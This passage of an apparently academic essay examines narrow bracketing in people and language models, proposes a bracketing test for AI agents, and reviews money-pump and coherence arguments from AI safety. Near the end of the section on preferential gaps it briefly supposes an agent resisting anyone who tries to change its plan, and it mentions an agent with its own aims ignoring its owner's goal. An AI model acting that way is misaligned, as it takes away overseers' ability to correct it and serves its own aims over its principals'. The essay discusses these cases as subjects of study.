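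Broad bracketing was also much more common with fruit than with assets. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may be more willing to combine budgets when a task seems to have a right answer than when it depends on their preferences. They also found weak signs of learning, as students came somewhat closer to broad bracketing in their second two-budget round, but only in the fruit version.

### Ignoring work in plain sight

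People might bracket narrowly because they reasonably decide that combining two budgets isn't worth the thought it takes. Fallucchi and Kaufmann tested this explanation by making the sums trivial. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decode sequences of letters into numbers. Then they asked how much extra pay each worker would want for decoding 15 more sequences.

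- One group chose between 15 sequences in total and 30 in total.
- Another group had to do 15 sequences anyway, and chose between no extra sequences and 15 extra.
- A third group had no required sequences, and also chose between no extra sequences and 15 extra.

The first two groups faced the same totals of work and pay, so broad bracketers would have asked for the same amount in both. In one scenario, the group that saw totals asked for $2.88 on average, and the group that saw extras asked for $2.07. Across both scenarios, how the choice was split changed the average by 13–28%.

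The second and third groups saw identical options, so narrow bracketers would have asked for the same amount in both. The second group asked for $2.07 and the third for $2.31, a difference that was only weakly significant. Decoding gets more tiring as it goes on, so if workers in the second group had taken their 15 required sequences into account, they should have asked for more than the third group for the next 15, but they asked for less.

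To bracket broadly, a worker only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the offered pay, and the top of the same page showed the required work. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that the narrow bracketing in their experiment was a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort. Their conclusion is persuasive for this task, but people may still bracket narrowly to save effort in harder ones.

Reminders seem to have helped only a little. In one scenario of a follow-up, workers asked for $2.96 when they read that the extra sequences came "after" the required ones, $2.72 when they read "before", and $2.70 when the wording didn't mention the order. The differences were weakly significant at best.

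### Treating a hedge as another bet

Partial-narrow bracketing describes few of Ellis and Freeman's subjects, but it does much better in an experiment on insurance. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, gave 176 people in Toulouse the chance to buy gambles at various prices, with 228 choices per person. One of the gambles paid €10 with a 50% chance, and otherwise nothing. People met it in three situations:

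- They held no other risk, so the gamble was an ordinary bet.
- They already had a chance of winning €10, which came good exactly when the gamble did not. Buying the gamble secured a €10 gain.
- They already had a chance of losing €10, and the loss happened exactly when the gamble paid. Buying the gamble cancelled the loss.

Someone who dislikes risk and brackets broadly should pay less than €5 for the bet but more than €5 for the gamble that secures a gain. A completely narrow bracketer should pay the same in all three situations. The subjects fell in between. They paid more for a hedge than for a bet, so they must have noticed some of its value as insurance. But they paid slightly less than €5 on average to secure the gain, and only about €3.70 to cancel the loss.

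Across all the gambles, people who avoided risk in the ordinary bets paid about €1.30 less than other subjects for hedges that secured a gain and about €1.50 less for hedges that cancelled a loss. Insurance should appeal most to people who dislike risk, but their lower payments make sense if they saw the hedge partly as another gamble. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result, because everyone had to answer a question about their final earnings correctly before starting.

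Zheng and Zhou estimated a weight for each person. As with λ, a weight of 1 means completely narrow bracketing. They put 28.4% of people at 0, 29.6% at 1 and 42% in between. Ellis and Freeman classed only about 5% of their subjects as partial-narrow bracketers.

Part of the gap comes from the methods, because only Ellis and Freeman penalise the partial-narrow rule for being flexible. Zheng and Zhou also had to estimate tastes along with bracketing. Their main model assumes one curvature of utility for all men and another for all women, so an unusual taste could show up as an intermediate weight. They got similar results after allowing tastes to vary more, which makes this less of a worry. Still, the fruit experiment had a known payoff and almost nobody in it bracketed partially, so it is the better guide to how common partial bracketing is in general. Hedging may be a special case because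 the two risks are so visibly linked that people notice the link, though they don't give it full weight.

### Older language models and split totals

None of the three language-model studies discussed here gives a model two choices to make at once and scores only the total. They test several related habits, and one of their questions comes close to testing bracketing.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic questions from psychology to twelve models, 100 times each. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are now history. They came from four families:

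| Family | Large model | Smaller model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Bini and colleagues gave language models a question about a shopping trip that they label "narrow framing." A customer buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15 learns that another branch, five minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $10. In a second scenario, the jacket costs $15 and the calculator costs $125, or $120 at the other branch. The bill is $140 and the saving is $5 in both cases, but people are more willing to drive when the calculator costs $15. GPT-4 gave the typical human answers 81% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B always did. Claude 3 Opus never did, but its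 answers didn't count as rational either.

This result shows that three of the four large models judged a saving against the price of one item instead of the whole bill. It doesn't show how they would handle two linked choices, because each scenario contains only one decision, whether to make the drive, and the models were prompted to treat the scenarios as completely separate.

Another question is closer to bracketing, although Bini and colleagues use it to study attitudes to gains and losses. In one scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Counting the money already received, both scenarios offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $2,000 or $1,000. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took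 the sure amount in the first scenario and the gamble in the second, as most people do. Llama 3 70B chose the same way in both scenarios every time.

Ellis and Freeman treat such problems as a special case of bracketing, where one part of the decision has only one option. By that standard, three of the four large models failed to bracket broadly, because they chose differently when the same total was divided differently, much like the workers with the required sequences. A narrow bracketer that avoids risk when it stands to gain and seeks it when it stands to lose would answer this way, but we can't conclude from this question that these models followed the narrow rule in general.

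Across all six questions about preferences, large models were about 33 percentage points less likely to give rational answers than smaller models of the same generation, and newer models were about 23 points less likely than older ones. These figures pool questions about several biases, so they are only weak evidence about bracketing. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models imitate human preferences.

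Bini and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points, and telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about as much. In a longer prompt, they explained how to calculate expected utility and told the models to include existing wealth in every outcome, which amounts to telling them to bracket broadly. This prompt did no better than the short one on the three questions where they tried it, including the one about money already received. Adding a summary of research on human biases, with advice to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

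### One gamble or many

Repeating a gamble is another way to test whether an agent considers the total outcome. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nine gambles, to play either once or repeatedly. One gave an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500. Each play gains 750 yuan on average, so an overall loss becomes unlikely over many plays.

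GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both accepted more often when the gamble was repeated. According to Zhou and colleagues' regression estimates, GPT-4 accepted about 74% of single gambles and 87% of repeated ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were about 87% and 92%. An agent that judged each play in isolation would have accepted equally often in both cases, so these models, though now long out of date, took the repetition into account.

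However, the models made only one choice, whether to accept the whole series, so the offer had already combined the plays for them. An agent that decides on the same gamble one play at a time may behave differently, as people do. Ellis and Freeman describe an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters in which subjects invested less in a risky asset when they decided period by period than when they had to fix their investments for three periods in advance.

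### Reasoning models are steadier, which makes bracketing harder to see

More recent models trained to reason are less easily swayed. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two gambles. They changed the order of the gambles, presented the payoffs as gains or as losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. They sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes.

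The best-known models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 made almost the same choices regardless of order or framing. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models, and their choices shifted a lot. They were even more sensitive to gain and loss framing than the human subjects were. When Ge and colleagues compared pairs of open models, those trained in mathematical reasoning consistently fell into the steadier group. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical counterpart behaved like a reasoning model.

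These were single choices with nothing to combine, so they don't show whether reasoning models also bracket more broadly. A model's choice between two gambles could be unaffected by their order and still fail to account for a third gamble elsewhere in its task.

The results also suggest that gambles for money are a poor test of whether reasoning models bracket narrowly. Ge and colleagues compared every model with an imaginary risk-neutral agent, which always takes the higher average payoff. Bracketing makes no difference to this agent's choices between gambles for money. The reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models.

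A reasoning model could therefore avoid choosing A with D in the paired gambles without adding the two gambles together. This comparison uses only three basic pairs of gambles, so the models may not be risk-neutral in other cases. But a tester who wants to see how they bracket should use a payoff that depends on how the choices combine.

### A bracketing test for AI agents

The fruit experiment has such a payoff, and it would be easy to run on an AI agent. The tester would tell the agent that its owner's payment depends on the total number of apples and oranges, give it the formula, and let it spend the two budgets of 30 and 24 tokens. Three results are especially informative:

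| Bought with 30 tokens | Bought with 24 tokens | Payment | What the agent considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | $15.96 | Each budget alone |
| 5 apples, 5 oranges | 2 apples, 9 oranges | $16.32 | The first purchase, when making the second |
| 10 apples | 12 oranges | $17.56 | Both budgets together |

The tester could present the separate budgets within one prompt, in different turns of a conversation, or to different copies of the agent. Each arrangement corresponds to a different way deployed agents divide their work.

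When the test uses one prompt, the agent sees both budgets and the formula at once, so it has all the information it needs. If it still buys the first combination in the table, it has failed to use that information, like the purchasing agent with the monitors and chairs. The tester should also offer the possible totals as a single list. If an agent can't pick the best total from the list, it has trouble with the formula, and its purchases are weak evidence about bracketing.

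A low payment isn't enough to show narrow bracketing here either. The tester needs to repeat the 24-token budget alone and next to several other budgets, and check that the agent buys 4 apples and 6 oranges each time. Spending half the tokens on each fruit gives the same purchase, so the test should include the 8-token budget, where an even split and narrow maximising lead to different baskets. The test should also vary the order and wording, since conversational models are sensitive to both. New numbers would help too. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data.

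Passing this version would show that an agent can bracket broadly, but not that it does so at work, where it seldom gets an exact formula or a complete list of the parts. People bracketed broadly most often in the fruit experiment, so this may well be the easiest version for agents too. An agent that can run code might check every combination, so the tester should run the test both with and without that tool.

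When the budgets come in **separate turns**, the agent spends the 30 tokens before it sees the second budget, so buying 5 apples and 5 oranges is not a mistake. The second purchase tests for narrow bracketing. With 5 of each already in the basket, the best choice is 2 apples and 9 oranges, but a narrow bracketer still buys 4 apples and 6 oranges. If the agent does this, the tester can ask it what it bought earlier. A correct answer suggests that the agent had access to the first purchase and didn't use it, while a wrong answer suggests a problem with its memory.

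In another version, the tester describes both budgets at the start but still asks for the purchases one at a time. An agent that plans ahead would begin by buying 10 apples. One that begins with 5 of each may be bracketing narrowly or may be short-sighted, and the tester can't tell which from this version alone. Comparing its choices with those it makes in the one-prompt version would help, because there it makes both purchases together.

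This arrangement is the closest to how an agent works through a long task. But two purchases are much easier to keep track of in a short conversation than when they are separated by hours of other work. A tester would have to put realistic work between the purchases to learn how quickly the bracket narrows.

**Separate copies.** Each copy of the agent spends one budget and can't see what the other buys. If neither copy knows that the other exists, both will buy as narrow bracketers do, and the $1.60 loss comes from the system's setup. In a more interesting test, both copies know both budgets and the formula, so each could work out the best plan independently and carry out its own half.

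But a copy's purchase now depends on what it predicts the other copy will buy. Suppose the copy with 30 tokens predicts that the other will buy 4 apples and 6 oranges. Its best response is 6 apples and 4 oranges, which brings the total to 10 of each. A tester looking only for 5 and 5 or for 10 and 0 would misread this purchase, because the copy has considered the total but doesn't predict that the other copy will do the same. Asking each copy to predict the other's purchase would show whether a purchase like this comes from narrow bracketing or from the copy's prediction about the other.

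Results from this arrangement apply to the whole system, including how it shares information, not just to the model. Two copies of the same model could do badly when isolated and well when they share a record.

In all three arrangements, an agent buying narrowly in 73% of its runs would not be comparable with 73% of people being narrow bracketers. Results from 100 students show how people differ from one another. Bini and colleagues treat each run of a model as one participant, but 100 runs of one model show only how regularly that model makes a choice. A tester would have to report the results separately for each model version, prompt and set of tools.

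Using a known formula also limits the test to agents that accept the owner's goal. An agent with its own aims might ignore the formula, and its purchases would then reveal neither its aims nor its bracketing. For such an agent, the tester could use Ellis and Freeman's other method, which compares choices across rounds without assuming a particular goal. This works only if the agent's preferences are reasonably stable. An agent whose choices change with the order of the options would fail the tests of both narrow and broad bracketing, however it brackets.

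## What money pumps show about judging one trade at a time

In a money pump, an agent accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up losing money. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. People in AI safety have used them to predict that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, since any other agent would supposedly keep losing money. Both arguments depend on how many trades the agent considers at once.

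*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) starts with a story about a dean in 1955. A newly hired academic holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean can also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. The academic's preferences therefore form a cycle, with full preferred to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges $20 for each swap.

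| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Reason for accepting | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Assistant | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant | Associate | Higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| 3 | Associate | Full | Higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back, is $60 poorer, and would make the same swaps again. A simple instruction could give an AI agent the same problem. Suppose a purchasing agent always picks the better-reviewed of two products unless it costs over $50 more. If three products cost $100, $140 and $180, and the more expensive ones have better reviews, the agent will pick the $140 product over the $100 one, the $180 product over the $140 one, and the $100 product over the $180 one.

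### Seeing the whole package

The academic follows what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, assessing each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make. This is narrow bracketing between the steps of a task. Together, the three swaps amount to paying $60 for a contract the academic already had, and nobody would accept that as a single offer.

The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). An agent that would pay $20 for any one of the swaps need not be willing to pay $60 for all three. Once it sees where the trades lead, it can refuse the next one, even if it would have accepted that trade on its own.

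The same objection applies to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather.

Philosophers use such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. One axiom listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* is that the probability of one or the other of two incompatible events happening equals the sum of their probabilities. It will certainly either rain or not rain, so the agent's two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

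However, the agent loses money only if it also values a package of bets at the sum of what each bet is worth to it alone. A broad bracketer with the same beliefs would notice that the two tickets together pay exactly $1. After buying the first for 60 cents, it would pay at most 40 cents for the second. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt traces this objection to Schick and to a 1978 article by Henry Kyburg.

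The broad bracketer avoids the sure loss, but its beliefs are still faulty. It would pay 60 cents for whichever ticket came first, which is too much for at least one of them, since the true chances can't both be 60%. The Dutch book therefore reveals a mistake even if the agent never buys both tickets. Armendt similarly thinks the argument has more value than most of its critics believe, but doesn't claim that everyone must accept its conclusion.

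### Pumps for agents that look ahead

The dean's original scheme fails if the academic knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last one. As an associate professor, the academic would accept the third swap, so accepting the second means ending up with the full professorship and $60 less. The academic would rather remain an assistant professor who has paid only $20, and so stops after the first swap. The academic doesn't consider this a loss, because the assistant professorship was worth the $20.

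Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that gets around this by making the exploiter persistent. In Gustafsson's version, the dean repeats any offer that the academic refuses, up to three offers in total. Refusing the second swap only delays it, because the academic will accept it when the dean asks again. The academic is therefore choosing between finishing as an associate professor and finishing as a full professor who has paid and got nothing for it, and prefers the full professorship.

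That argument assumes that the academic would still expect to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is debatable. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, use a pump that avoids the problem, because the agent gives in at the very first offer. With the dean's contracts, it works like this:

1. The dean offers to make no more offers if the academic pays $20 to keep the full professorship.
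2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers a free swap to the associate professorship.
3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers a free swap to the assistant professorship.

The academic could keep the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. But the academic prefers an assistant professorship to a full one and so would accept the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the assistant professorship. The academic prefers the associate professorship to that, so would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to the associate professorship, which the academic pays $20 to avoid. Gustafsson extends the scheme so that an agent with suitable preferences pays over $1 million.

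This is a good reply to the claim that looking ahead is enough, but a weaker reply to Schick, because the academic still leaves out part of the package. Gustafsson assumes that an agent's choice at each point should depend only on what it can still reach from there. The academic considers all the later offers but gives no weight to earlier offers or plans. An agent that decided at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would keep both the contract and the $20.

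Gustafsson argues that such an agent has no good reason to stick to its plan. When the third offer comes, it prefers the assistant professorship, so refusing means choosing against its preference. It could change its preferences when it adopts the plan, but that would mean the original preferences were at fault. If adopting the plan removed its ability to accept later offers, the agent would have a way to bind itself that the original problem didn't include.

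This is persuasive for cyclic preferences, because each of the three contracts is worse than one of the others, so even an agent that sees everything at once has no best contract to plan for. An academic who brackets broadly can see that paying $20 to end up with the same contract is a waste, but still can't tell which contract to take.

But Gustafsson is asking which preferences are rational, and says it doesn't matter how unlikely the pump is. The owner of an AI agent wants to know how much money the agent will lose. A developer can give the agent a rule against paying for what it could have kept, whether or not obeying that rule is rational.

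### Options that cannot be compared

An agent without cyclic preferences can still lose money if it can't compare some of its options. Suppose an agent is booking a company retreat and has a reservation at a beach hotel with breakfast included (A+), which it prefers to the same hotel without breakfast (A). It could also book a mountain lodge (B), but its instructions give it no way to weigh the beach against the mountains, so it has no preference between the lodge and the hotel, with or without breakfast.

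Philosophers say that the agent has a preferential gap between the hotel and the lodge, because it prefers neither and adding breakfast to the hotel doesn't change that. If the agent were indifferent, it would find the two equally good, and adding breakfast would tip it towards the hotel.

Someone now offers the agent the lodge in exchange for the hotel with breakfast, and then offers the hotel without breakfast in exchange for the lodge. The agent sees no reason to object to either swap. If it accepts both, it loses breakfast and gains nothing. If it decides each swap by tossing a coin, this will happen a quarter of the time.

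Gaps matter for AI safety because an agent with gaps in its preferences can't be an expected utility maximiser. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, rules out gaps. Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse by its own standards.

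In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems that these writers cite and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern choices that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness.

One commenter replied with a short theorem. If an agent puts a price on every switch between two states, and no series of switches can pump it for money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. As the commenter acknowledged, an agent that can price every switch already has no gaps in its preferences. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

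### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences can protect themselves by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the hotel with breakfast, the retreat agent would refuse the hotel without breakfast and keep the lodge. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the lodge and the hotel without breakfast.

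Thornley proves that, even in longer sequences of trades, the rule won't exclude the better of two remaining options if the agent knows what trades are coming, looks ahead, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could do harm only by excluding Y as worse than X when Z was even worse than Y. But then both options would be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would never have turned X down.

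An agent needs memory to follow the rule. Suppose the retreat agent holds the lodge and is offered the hotel without breakfast. It may swap if it started with the lodge, but it must refuse if it gave up the hotel with breakfast to get the lodge. A narrow bracketer always makes the same choice from the same menu, so it can't treat these two cases differently. To follow the rule, it would have to widen its bracket to include earlier trades, or at least the best options it had turned down. An agent that starts afresh at each step would need an external record of them.

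Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows how much of an agent's protection against money pumps depends on looking beyond the current trade. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by accident. Petersen proves that when outcomes don't involve chance, an agent that judges each trade alone can still be unexploitable, provided that its preferences contain no cycles, including cycles that pass through options it finds equally good, and that it avoids options that are worse than others on the same menu.

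To be opportunistic, the agent has to plan. Under Petersen's rule, it considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. An agent that looks ahead and follows this rule is opportunistic, even when some events are uncertain. Looking ahead in the standard way, without the comparison with earlier points, doesn't guarantee that the agent will be opportunistic.

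Narrow bracketing is therefore less dangerous for the retreat agent than for the academic. Nobody can force the agent to lose its breakfast, although it may lose it by accident. This applies to swapping one holding for another, but arbitrage across two simultaneous choices, as with the server jobs, doesn't require a cycle.

Gustafsson does describe a pump that forces an agent with gaps to pay, if it is cautious and judges each offer only by what can follow. Suppose small fees don't affect the retreat agent's comparison of the hotel with the lodge. It holds the hotel booking and will receive up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

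1. Keep the hotel for a $10 fee.
2. Keep the hotel for a $20 fee.
3. Swap to the lodge for free.
4. Swap to the lodge for a $10 fee.

The agent would keep the hotel for free if it refused all four offers. But it might accept or refuse the fourth, so refusing the third risks paying $10 for a lodge it could have had for nothing. Refusing the third can't lead to anything it prefers to the free lodge, so it would accept. At the second offer, it might pay the $20 or wait for the lodge. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $20 fee and, again, can't lead to anything it prefers, so the agent pays $10.

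Thornley's rule stops this. An agent that had turned down the free lodge would never pay $10 for it, and one that had refused a $10 fee would never pay $20, so the agent can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson objects that options the agent has turned down are gone and should no longer affect its choice. He may be right about rationality, but Thornley is asking whether advanced agents will have complete preferences. An agent has little reason to complete its preferences if it can avoid the losses by keeping a short record of what it has turned down, without ever acting against the preferences it has.

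### An agent as a committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that handles gaps in its preferences by keeping whatever it has. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It behaves like a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees.

A two-member committee is enough to represent the retreat agent. Both members prefer the hotel with breakfast to the hotel without it, so they agree to add breakfast whenever they can. One member ranks the lodge last and vetoes any move from the hotel to the lodge. The other ranks the lodge first and vetoes any move back. The committee therefore can't go from the hotel with breakfast to the hotel without it by way of the lodge. It doesn't need a record of earlier offers, because its current booking determines what it will accept.

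Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee of this kind, whose members each have an ordinary utility function. A financial market is one such committee. Each trader pursues their own interests, but the market as a whole has no utility function, because its behaviour also depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders.

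This describes the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the agent contains separate modules. How real modules behave together depends on the algorithm that combines them. The committee's preferences also don't determine what it would book if it had no reservation.

A committee with vetoes can also miss sure gains. Suppose it holds the hotel without breakfast and could swap it for the lodge, then swap the lodge for the hotel with breakfast. Both members would end up better off, but the first member vetoes the first swap.

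For this reason, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew the earlier claim that such agents don't necessarily do worse than they could. In their example, two people, David and John, share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that on half the evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. If each agrees in advance not to use his veto, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

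If the offers of pepperoni came three times as often as the offers of anchovy, David would lose out, because his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell would then have him give up his veto only with some probability, chosen to keep the amount of anchovy eaten the same as before. The only effect is then to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which both eaters prefer.

Once both have given up these vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them and become a utility maximiser. This would undermine safety proposals that rely on gaps, such as giving an agent preferences only between trajectories of equal length.

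The contract works by widening the bracket, because David and John consider all their evenings at once when they sign it. Yet they ignore future offers when they decide on a particular swap. Wentworth and Lorell admit this combination is odd, but suggest that a designer or a training process might look ahead on the agent's behalf. They also assume that both members have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

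Petersen's results weaken the case for signing. An agent that foresees both swaps in the hotel example can plan to make them and get its breakfast without deciding whether it prefers beaches to mountains. If it can't foresee the second swap, it doesn't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to fill the gap in its preferences itself. The case for signing remains strongest when a designer or training process accounts for offers that the agent can't foresee.

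Another worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences will gradually act as if it had none, because each choice commits it to a side. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still doesn't prefer hay. When the agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices can fill some gaps, but Petersen proves that this effect is limited and doesn't occur if no new options appear.

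This is less reassuring if the danger lies in what the agent does once it starts carrying out a plan. Even if it picked that plan arbitrarily and could have picked another, it might still resist anyone who tried to change the plan.

### What coherence scores measure in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how coherent the preferences of real language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred. Each model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

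They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the prediction is about 84%. The better these predictions match the answers, the closer the language model's choices come to fitting one ranking.

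Larger models fitted better and gave more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets contained one. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25% of sets, so this is strong evidence that the answers weren't arbitrary.

It also gives some protection against a money pump, although less than the percentage suggests. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would leave roughly 200,000 cycles that an exploiter could look for. Many of these probably involve outcomes that the model barely distinguishes, so even a small fee might make it refuse the trade.

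The method has trouble detecting gaps, where a model can't compare two outcomes, because the model still has to answer "A" or "B". An even split could mean a gap, indifference, or a habit of picking whichever option comes first. To find a gap, a tester would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that decisive answers alone don't show that preferences are coherent.

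More importantly for bracketing, the models answered each question separately, and no answer affected the outcome of another question. An agent can be perfectly consistent on such a test and still combine its choices badly. The square-root agent ranks all gambles by one utility function, so its preferences have no cycles. Yet when it faced two choices between a sure sum and a coin toss, it ended up $19 worse off than it could have been, however the coin fell.

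Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something different, which is whether a model's mistakes are consistent. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

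The title comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. Hägele and colleagues expect failures due to bias to look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures due to variance to look more like industrial accidents. They found that variance came to dominate as models grew larger in a synthetic environment.

This finding and that of Mazeika and colleagues can both be true. Theirs concerns answers about preferences, averaged over many attempts, while this one concerns how errors on a task vary between attempts. Also, error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model's answers vary less. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

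Error-incoherence doesn't detect narrow bracketing either. An agent that always spends the two fruit budgets separately, earning $15.96 when it could have earned $17.56, makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is zero. It could also rank every pair of baskets correctly when asked one pair at a time. To find its mistake, a tester would have to ask it to rank the combined baskets, give it the two budgets to spend, and check whether it bought the combination it had ranked first.

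## Reasons for deciding part by part

The losses described so far are relative to an agent that weighs every combination of choices correctly. A real agent may lack the time, information or self-control to do that, or may be unable to tell what some of its choices will lead to. Each of these limits is a possible reason to decide part by part.

### Too many combinations

With n yes-or-no choices there are 2^n combinations. Ten choices give 1,024, which a computer can check almost instantly. Thirty give about a billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that decides each of the 300 choices separately considers only 600 options.

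A clever method might find the best combination without checking them all. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, argues that for most utility functions no fast method exists. The main theorem has four assumptions:

- The agent is rational, meaning that its choices always maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. This need not be the function its owner has in mind.
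- Its choices are tractable. The time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power, such as the square or the cube, of the length of the menu's description.
- Its preferences are symmetric, so it doesn't care which part of the decision a payoff comes from. An investor might feel this way about income from different shares.
- P ≠ NP. This is a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science, which implies that hundreds of well-known problems have no fast general solution.

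The agent must be able to handle any set of separate menus, including menus of correlated gambles. Camara proves that its utility function then has to be a sum of separate scores, one for each part:

u(x_1, …, x_n) = f(x_1) + … + f(x_n).

An agent with this utility function loses nothing by deciding each part separately, so an observer can't tell it from a narrow bracketer. If it cares only about its total income, it must also be risk-neutral. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) isn't enough, because it makes deciding separately safe only when the gambles are independent.

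The proof turns a hard problem into a set of gambles. Suppose an agent planning a party must make n yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hold it outdoors and whether to hire a band. Each guest names two wishes, for example "outdoors" and "no band", and is content if at least one is met. Satisfying as many guests as possible is a problem called MAX 2-SAT, which has no fast general solution unless P = NP.

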